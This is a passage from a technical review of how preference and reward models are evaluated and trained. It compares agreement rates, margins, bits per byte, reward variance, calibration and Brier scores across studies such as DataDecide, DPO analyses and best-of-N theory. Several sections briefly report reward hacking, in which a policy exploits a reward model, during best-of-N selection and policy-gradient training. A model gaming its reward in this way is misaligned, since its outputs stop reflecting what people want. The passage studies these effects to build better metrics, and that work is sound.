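Suppose 25 models have agreement rates from 0.60 to 0.70, and a typical model's rate has a standard deviation of 0.005 across checkpoints. If both means are 0.65, they cancel and the ratio is 0.10/0.005, or 20. But models next to each other in the ranking are on average only 0.004 apart, which is less than the standard deviation.

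Dividing by the mean is unreliable for measures that can be zero. If two models have the same checkpoint standard deviation of 0.01 but mean margins of 0.10 and 0.001, their relative noise is 0.1 and 10. A tester who uses centred agreement or a mean margin should therefore not divide either the spread or the standard deviation by the mean, since the two are already in the same units.

To test the signal-to-noise ratio, Heineman and colleagues used models trained on 25 different text collections. They measured how often two collections ranked in the same order with small models as with 1B models. This share, called decision accuracy, is an agreement rate with a chance level of 50%. Across benchmarks, decision accuracy correlated with the signal-to-noise ratio (R = 0.79), but only weakly with signal or noise alone.

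A larger benchmark didn't always have a better ratio. A set of 16 subtasks from MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects, had a higher ratio than the full test, and using it raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, though some of that gain may come from choosing the subtasks with hindsight. Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints also raised decision accuracy, from 68.9% to 71.3% on the 30-task average for models with 60 million parameters.

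### Bits per byte against accuracy

Heineman and colleagues then replaced the usual metric of each of 30 benchmarks, such as accuracy or the share of programs that pass their tests, with bits per byte. This is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer in bits, divided by the answer's length in bytes, so lower values are better. If a model gives a 40-byte answer a probability of 1/1,024, the negative log-likelihood is 10 bits, or 0.25 bits per byte.

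The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio for 1B models and the share of rankings by 150M models that hold at 1B.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual metric | Ratio, bits per byte | Rankings that hold, usual metric | Rankings that hold, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 30 tasks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (coding) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
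| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

The gains are largest on mathematics and coding. Small models solve very few of these problems, so the number solved can stay near zero while the probability they assign to the correct solution rises.

PIQA is a small exception. Twenty-five collections make 300 pairs, so its fall from 73.3% to 72.7% means that two more pairs came out in the wrong order. The improvement for the 30-task average amounts to 20 pairs. All 300 pairs share the same 25 models, so they carry less information than 300 independent comparisons would.

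The exceptions are more serious when researchers extrapolate from small models to predict the score of a model with 13 billion parameters. Using bits per byte cut the relative prediction error for the 30-task average from 2.3% to 0.4%, but raised it from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD and from 3.5% to 18.6% on the quiz benchmark Jeopardy. Both benchmarks had slightly better signal-to-noise ratios with bits per byte, so a steadier score isn't always easier to extrapolate. Relative errors in the two metrics are also hard to compare, because they depend on where each scale has its zero.

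The improvement in decision accuracy also needs qualifying, because Heineman and colleagues rank the small and the large models by the same metric. The bits-per-byte column therefore shows how well the small models' bits per byte predicts the large models' bits per byte. It doesn't show whether bits per byte predicts the large model's accuracy, which some developers need to know.

The evidence is also indirect for preference pairs, because bits per byte doesn't involve a rejected response. If training makes both responses in a pair ten times as probable, bits per byte improves, but the log-likelihood margin and the ranking stay the same.

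### When wrong answers count

The closest test of a margin is in *DataDecide*, by Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), who trained models on 25 text collections. Heineman and colleagues later used these models, which come in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. For ten multiple-choice benchmarks, Magnusson and colleagues checked how well several metrics on small models predict which collection gives the more accurate 1B model. The target is always accuracy, so accuracy has an advantage over the continuous metrics because it is used to predict the same measure at a larger scale.

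One of the metrics, called margin, is the average difference between the probability of the correct answer and that of the most probable wrong answer. Accuracy is the share of questions on which this difference is positive, if both metrics use the same length normalisation. The two metrics are thus the mean margin and the agreement rate for a single list, with the most probable wrong answer in place of the rejected response.

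In this test, averaging the margins had no clear advantage over counting how many were positive, which gives accuracy. As models grew, the average margin's decision accuracy tracked that of accuracy. At small sizes, the plain probability of the correct answer predicted better than either measure on five of the ten benchmarks. Near the target size, accuracy and the margin tended to predict better than this probability, whose decision accuracy sometimes fell.

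The total probability of all the answers, right and wrong, did about as well as the probability of the correct answer. The total can't measure a preference for the right answer, since it counts the wrong ones equally. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may reflect how much text from the benchmark's domain a model was trained on. If so, a small model's exposure to a domain is a better guide to its later accuracy than its choice between answers, which may still be close to random.

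Continuous scores did help predict accuracy in coding. On two coding benchmarks, using the probability of the correct solution raised decision accuracy from about chance to 80%. On two mathematics benchmarks, decision accuracy stayed near chance, but it rose above 80% when the researchers also ranked the large models by probability. This suggests much of the gain on Minerva MATH in the table comes from predicting probability instead of accuracy. But 1B models solve few mathematics problems, so their accuracy ranking may be too noisy for any metric to predict.

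*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses the same suite to test metrics that need no benchmark answers. It scores small models on reasoning text written by Llama-3.3-70B. One of its baselines, rBridge, weights each token's log-likelihood by the probability that the expert model gave that token. These scores also measure how well a model predicts good text, without comparing it to a rejected alternative.

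In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain why scores are less predictable when they depend on the probabilities of wrong answers. For five model families, they measured how strongly the score on each benchmark question correlated with the compute used in training. When the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer, about 90% of ARC Challenge questions had a correlation above 0.75. When they rescaled the probabilities of the available answers to add up to 1, only 40% did.

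Accuracy lowered the correlations further. The Brier score, a continuous measure based on squared errors in the rescaled probabilities, left them almost unchanged from the 40% stage. A continuous score therefore preserves more of the correlation than a count of correct answers does, but it can't restore what was already lost because of the wrong answers.

In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct answer on a question with four choices. If the three wrong answers split the rest equally, each gets 0.2, and the model is right with a margin of +0.2. If one wrong answer gets all of the remaining 0.6, the model is wrong with a margin of −0.2. In real models, the probabilities of correct and wrong answers usually both rise with training, but the probability of wrong answers can vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of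 the correct answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't average out over many questions, because accuracy and the Brier score aren't linear. This objection is weaker for the raw log-likelihood margin on preference pairs, because the mean margin equals the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses minus that of the rejected ones. The rejected response also stays the same between checkpoints, whereas the strongest wrong answer can change. The raw mean margin might therefore be steadier than the margin in DataDecide. A tester could check this by scoring preference pairs with the DataDecide models.

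### Why DPO widens margins without correcting rankings

In the experiments above, the models learned from ordinary text. DPO trains on the preference pairs themselves, so it would be expected to improve the rankings directly. Chen and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with three random seeds each. They followed a sample of 1,000 training pairs and sorted them by whether the starting model and the current model ranked them correctly.

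The reward margin grew steadily, except on pairs that the model ranked correctly at first and later got wrong. But when the loss on held-out data was lowest, which is when a developer would normally stop training, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially misranked. The agreement rate rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Poor generalisation can't explain this, because the model had trained on these pairs.

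The explanation lies in the difference between the reward margin and the model's own log-likelihood margin. Let g be the current model's log-likelihood margin, and let c be the amount by which the starting model favoured the rejected response:

g = log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)

c = log π₀(y⁻) − log π₀(y⁺)

The reward margin is then

d = β(g + c)

At the start of training, g is −c, so d is zero for every pair. The model ranks the pair correctly once g reaches zero, which means that d has to reach βc. The DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(d) and falls as d grows. The ranking is therefore correct if and only if

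loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

Chen and colleagues prove this theorem. The table applies it with β = 0.1. The last column gives the pair's weight in a training update, σ(−d), when the ranking flips, as a share of its weight at the start.

| c, in nats | Reward margin needed | Loss needed (0.693 at the start) | Remaining weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 76% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 24% |
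| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 1% |

For two 100-token responses, a c of 20 is a difference of 0.2 nats per token, and the spread of per-token margins in Li's experiment was at least three times as large. Large gaps are more likely between long responses because per-token differences add up, and Chen and colleagues found that the hard pairs were substantially longer than the easy ones. A second obstacle, shown in the last column, is that the pair loses weight as its reward margin grows, even while the model still favours the wrong response.

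Suppose training raises g from −20 to −10 for the pair with c = 20, giving it a reward margin of 1. The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, but the model's own likelihoods don't. Over many such pairs, the mean of g would show this progress, but the agreement rate based on g wouldn't change until g became positive for some of them. A report on DPO training should therefore specify which margin it uses, and ideally give both the mean and the agreement rate for g.

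The ideal DPO solution would flip far more pairs than actual training does. If a share α of raters prefer y⁺, that solution has a reward margin of log[α/(1 − α)], so the ranking flips when α is greater than σ(βc). For c = 20 and β = 0.1, this means more than 88% of raters must prefer y⁺. Chen and colleagues calculated the ideal solution's agreement rates on AlpacaFarm for a range of β. For summed log-likelihoods, the median was between 93% and 99% for the four tuned models, whose actual rates were 40–42%.

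### Agreement and the quality of what a model writes

Chen and colleagues also compared the agreement rate of Pythia-2.8B during DPO training with its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. They used 500 responses to training prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Early in training, the two rates rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, the agreement rate kept rising but the win rate fell.

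The test loss was still falling at that point, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting. Chen and colleagues speculate that widening the reward margin too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. They saw a similar pattern in a second experiment, which varied how strongly the starting model influences the DPO loss. Both experiments used the same small model and an automated judge, so the rates may diverge at a different point with other models or judges.

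In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) build on this work with newer models. They argue that DPO's training signal gives too much weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly and too little to pairs it doesn't. SimPO, an earlier variant, drops the starting model, divides log-likelihoods by length and sets the same minimum margin for every pair. AMaPO raises that minimum for pairs that fall below the batch average and sets it to zero for the rest.

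The table compares the three methods on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset they trained on, and on AlpacaEval 2, a win-rate benchmark that corrects for response length.

| Starting model | Agreement: DPO / SimPO / AMaPO | Win rate: DPO / SimPO / AMaPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 69.7% / 78.0% / 79.3% | 15.1% / 21.5% / 24.3% |
| Llama3-8B Base | 64.7% / 78.1% / 77.3% | 18.2% / 22.0% / 26.4% |
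| Mistral-7B Instruct | 82.2% / 81.4% / 82.9% | 26.8% / 32.1% / 34.5% |
| Llama3-8B Instruct | 79.2% / 84.5% / 84.0% | 40.3% / 44.7% / 46.1% |

Ranked by win rate, the methods fall in the same order for all four models, with AMaPO first and DPO last. Ranked by agreement rate, they fall in that order only for Mistral-7B Base. A large gap in agreement, such as the 13 points between DPO and SimPO on Llama3-8B Base, comes with a gap in win rate, but agreement differences of a point or two don't reliably show which model writes better.

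The agreement rates may also depend on whether the margin is summed or length-normalised. The two margins can have different signs when the responses differ in length, although Deng and colleagues treat the signs as equivalent. SimPO and AMaPO train on length-normalised scores, so testing with those scores would favour them over DPO.

Deng and colleagues also varied β, which in AMaPO scales the log-likelihoods and the required margin. On Llama3-8B Base, the agreement rate and the win rate rose together until β was about 3 and then fell together. Large values of β also made the preferred responses less likely. In this experiment, unlike in the Pythia run, a developer could have taken a falling agreement rate as a sign that the writing was getting worse. The two results don't contradict each other, because Deng and colleagues compared separately trained models, whereas Chen and colleagues followed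 one model over time.

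## What a wide margin says about a reward model in use

Developers mainly use reward models to choose the response with the highest reward from several generated for the same prompt, or to train a language model to write responses that earn higher rewards. The size of the margins doesn't affect which response is chosen, but it can determine how well the training works.

### Choosing the best of several responses

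Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If three responses have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, it keeps the third, and it would do the same if the third reward were 0.51. Applying any strictly increasing function to the rewards changes neither this choice nor the agreement rate. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, however narrow its margins.

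For imperfect reward models, the result depends on how we measure their errors. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) compares two measures, both on responses drawn from the language model itself. The squared error is the average of (reward − true reward)². The pairwise error is the share of response pairs that the reward and the true reward put in different orders. A pair counts as half an error if only one of the two rewards ties. Without ties, the pairwise error is 1 − A for those pairs.

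A small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small squared error, or vice versa. Multiplying a perfect reward by ten leaves the pairwise error at zero but can make the squared error very large. If all true rewards lie between 0.50 and 0.51 and the reward model reverses their order within that range, its squared error is at most 0.0001, but it ranks every pair wrongly. Sriraman and Block prefer the pairwise error, partly because people usually supply only comparisons, so it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists.

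Best-of-N makes any response at most N times as likely as it is under the original language model. If the reward model has a pairwise error of ε, the win rate it predicts for best-of-N against the original model can therefore be wrong by at most Nε. With an ε of 1%, this limit is 10 percentage points for N = 10, but 100 points for N = 100, which rules nothing out. A large N makes reward hacking more likely, while a small N may miss the best responses.

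Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N sampling with a well-chosen N has the best possible worst-case guarantee on the win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, among all methods that draw responses and read their rewards. These include methods that use the size of the reward gaps, so if a developer knows only the pairwise error, the gaps can add very little to the guarantee. Sriraman and Block's remedy for reward hacking also uses only the order of the rewards. It returns a random response from the top 1/M of those drawn, such as one of the best 100 out of 1,000, so drawing more responses no longer makes the selection more extreme.

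These guarantees don't cover the average true reward, because a win rate counts narrow and large wins equally. A reward model might misrank only 1% of pairs, but if it sometimes ranks a dangerous response first, the average loss could still be large.

### Why training depends on the gaps

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy, and a policy gradient method makes its responses with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the policy chooses between two responses with equal probability. The slope of its average reward with respect to the difference between the two logits is a quarter of the gap between the rewards. A reward model that scores the responses 0.9 and 0.1 gives a slope of 0.2, while one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 gives a slope of 0.005. Both reward models rank the pair in the same order, but the first gives a training signal 40 times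 as strong.

Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, which is the variance of the rewards over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

reward variance = ½ × average of [r(y) − r(y′)]²

where y and y′ are independent draws from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The same limit applies to the true reward. A low variance makes the gradient small, and the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't recover quickly.

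Accuracy alone doesn't prevent this. Razin and colleagues show that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one makes it rise much faster. The accurate model gives nearly equal rewards to everything the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate one gives a single good response a much higher reward than all others, and can misrank nearly everything else. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable logit for every response, so the result may not hold for real language models.

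Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models, using an existing one, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five of the reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's rewards without changing their order. The table gives the results after they normalised all rewards to the same scale.

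| Reward model | Reward variance | Agreement, policy's own pairs | Agreement, UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

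Training with the compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, a less accurate reward model also produced better results than ArmoRM, although ArmoRM was the measure of success.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, but −0.28 with agreement on the policy's own pairs and −0.51 with agreement on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations rest on only a few reward models. The negative ones also depend on including the compressed model, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy isn't always negatively related to the gain. Variance and agreement on the policy's own pairs rise together among the five trained models, so this group can't be used to separate their effects. Comparing ArmoRM with its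 compressed copy does separate them, because the two rank every pair identically.

The less accurate models lose their advantage with longer training, when the true reward levels off sooner and may fall because of reward hacking. Developers often train for only a few epochs, though, so the early speed still matters.

High variance without accuracy doesn't help much either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The lowest-scoring reward model had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but not the largest gains in the true reward. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy.

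### Why benchmark margins can't replace reward variance

Unlike a mean margin on a benchmark, reward variance can be computed without labels and stays the same if the sign of every reward is reversed. A reward model with high variance could therefore be consistently wrong.

The two measures also use different responses. A reward model might separate a correct program from a buggy one by a wide margin, yet give nearly the same reward to every program a policy writes. Of the five trained models in the table, the one with the highest agreement on UltraFeedback had the lowest reward variance on the policy's own responses. To measure reward variance, a developer has to sample several responses per prompt from the policy and score them.

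Reward variance, like the mean margin, depends on scale. Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c² without adding any information. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that this rescaling didn't change the trends they observed. They explain that when the variance is low, noise can dominate the gradient estimates, and a larger scale amplifies that noise too. Separation helps when it is large relative to the overall scale of the rewards, so they normalised the rewards first.

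### How severe the misrankings are

A mean margin combines successes and errors, but they can also be reported separately. Let s₊ be the average size of the margin on correctly ranked pairs and s₋ the average size on misranked ones. Without ties,

mean margin = A × s₊ − (1 − A) × s₋

In the five-pair example, A is 0.6, s₊ is 0.27 and s₋ is 1.05, which gives a mean margin of −0.26. The average margin is about four times as large for errors as for successes, and neither the agreement rate nor the mean margin alone shows this.

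Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, measured the number and size of errors made by two reward models trained from Llama-3.1-8B on the same data. One used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The other also used the annotators' ratings of how much better a response was, and learned cut-off points that divide the margins into seven levels, from significantly worse to significantly better. On RewardBench, the Bradley–Terry model made 433 errors, with an average size of 3.827 and some as large as 20. The second model made 282 errors, with an average size of 0.501 and none above 2.5.

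Some of the 87% drop in error size may come from a smaller overall scale of rewards, though the fall in the number of errors doesn't depend on scale. The new method penalises large cut-off points, because training could otherwise keep lowering the loss by enlarging the rewards and the cut-off points together. This penalty also restrains the rewards. The ratio s₋/s₊ would be a fairer comparison, since a uniform change of scale cancels out.

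Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether the margins matched the rated strength of preference. On 448 test pairs, their method predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. They also fitted cut-off points to the finished reward models from three other methods that use the ratings in training. The best of these predicted the exact level 16.1% of the time and came within one level 48.7% of the time. Margins can therefore indicate the strength of a preference, but how well they do so depends on how the reward model was trained.

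Strength of preference differs from confidence. If everyone agrees that one response is slightly better, the Bradley–Terry model needs a large margin to represent their agreement, while the ordinal model should give a small one. A tester has to know which kind of reward model produced a margin before interpreting its size.

### When a margin can be read as confidence

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should correctly rank about 80% of the pairs on which it is 80% confident. The expected calibration error is calculated by grouping pairs by confidence, then averaging the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

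In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on users' reactions to about 186,000 chatbot responses instead of on preference pairs. Each reward is an expected satisfaction level between 1 and 4. On RM-Bench Normal, a benchmark of response pairs, accuracy rose steadily with the gap between the two rewards. About half the pairs had a gap above 0.2, and accuracy on those was 87%. Overall accuracy was 77.0% for the smaller of the two models and 78.4% for the larger, so accuracy on the other half must have been roughly 67 to 70%. A developer could have a person or a stronger model judge the pairs with smaller gaps.

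To turn gaps into probabilities, Peng and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits two constants a and b to labelled pairs:

confidence = σ(a × gap + b)

The constants were fitted on half the pairs and tested on the other half. The expected calibration error was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM. The 2.76% figure applies to the fitted probabilities and doesn't show that the raw gaps were calibrated. If b is zero, fitting a is the same as choosing τ = 1/a for the logistic margin, so one way to set τ is to fit a on labelled pairs.

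Peng and colleagues also used their reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Llama's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used ArmoRM. For each prompt, the training used only which of eight newly generated responses had the highest reward and which had the lowest. It didn't use the size of the gap, so the improvement isn't evidence that well-calibrated gaps help training.

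A reward model can also have a low calibration error when its confidence scores are uninformative. If it ranks 78% of pairs correctly and reports 78% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which rankings are more likely to be wrong.

### Scores that reward honest confidence

Log loss and the Brier score take both calibration and the usefulness of the probabilities into account. If p is the probability that the model gives to the response marked as preferred, then for a single pair

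log loss = −log p

Brier score = (1 − p)²

Lower values are better for both. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two responses and the model gives that response a probability of p. For a randomly chosen person, the expected scores are

log loss: −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

Brier score: 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²

The slope of the expected Brier score is 2(p − 0.7), so the score is lowest at p = 0.7. The expected log loss is also lowest there. A scoring rule is called proper if its average score is best when the stated probability is the true one.

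A bounded margin works differently. The logistic margin with τ = 1 is 2p − 1 when the person prefers the first response and −(2p − 1) when they prefer the second. Its expected value is

0.7(2p − 1) − 0.3(2p − 1) = 0.4(2p − 1)

which keeps rising until p = 1. The table compares the measures, with half credit for the tie at 0.5.

| Probability given to the first response | Agreement rate | Mean logistic margin | Brier score | Log loss |
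|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.294 | 1.389 |

The agreement rate treats all probabilities above 0.5 the same, so it neither rewards nor penalises overconfidence, whereas the mean margin rewards it. When people disagree about which response is better, a model that is 90% confident may do no better on the Brier score than one that always gives 50%. The mean margin and the Brier score no longer conflict when the label is beyond dispute, as with a correct program and a broken one, because full confidence is then right.

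A tester who already has logistic margins needs no new data to calculate the Brier score. Writing b for the logistic margin with τ = 1, the average Brier score is

[1 − 2 × (mean of b) + (mean of b²)] / 4

The last term is the penalty that the mean margin lacks. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can dominate its average, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1.

### Training on split votes

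The same arithmetic explains how labels affect the margins a reward model learns. If 70% of annotators prefer one response in a pair, a developer can train on that share (a soft label) or treat the majority's choice as certain (a hard label). With the soft label, the Bradley–Terry loss on the pair is lowest at a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

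In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) confirmed that soft labels lead to smaller margins. The table gives results for two of their four training sets, with reward models built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. PPE-P is the human-preference part of another reward model benchmark.

| Training set and benchmark | Accuracy, soft / hard | Brier score, soft / hard |
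|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% / 75.9% | 0.209 / 0.194 |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% / 57.1% | 0.236 / 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% / 77.7% | 0.169 / 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% / 60.3% | 0.267 / 0.285 |

Hard labels give a worse Brier score in three of the four rows. The exception is MultiPref on RewardBench, where the hard-label model is also more accurate. On PPE-P, three of the four Brier scores are above 0.25, the score for always predicting 50%, even though all four models rank well over half the pairs correctly. Their margins contain useful information about the order of a pair but overstate how certain that order is.

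A small margin remains ambiguous after soft-label training, because the responses may be equally good or the annotators may want different things. Fang and colleagues separate the two by predicting a mean reward r and a standard deviation s for each response:

P(first preferred) = Φ[(r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)]

Doubling every r and s leaves these probabilities unchanged, so preference pairs alone can't determine the scale. Fang and colleagues set the scale with two extra labels per response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. With HelpSteer3, this lowered the Brier score on RewardBench from 0.169 to between 0.141 and 0.167. The labels came from another reward model or from language-model judges, so some of the gain may come from information already in those models.

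Fang and colleagues then used reward models trained on MultiPref to select responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama and to train it, and they judged quality with a separate reward model. The soft-label and hard-label models performed similarly in best-of-N sampling, but in policy gradient training the hard-label model's results soon deteriorated because of reward hacking. The results of a model that predicted r and s without the extra labels deteriorated in the same way, so overconfident margins are unlikely to be the only cause.
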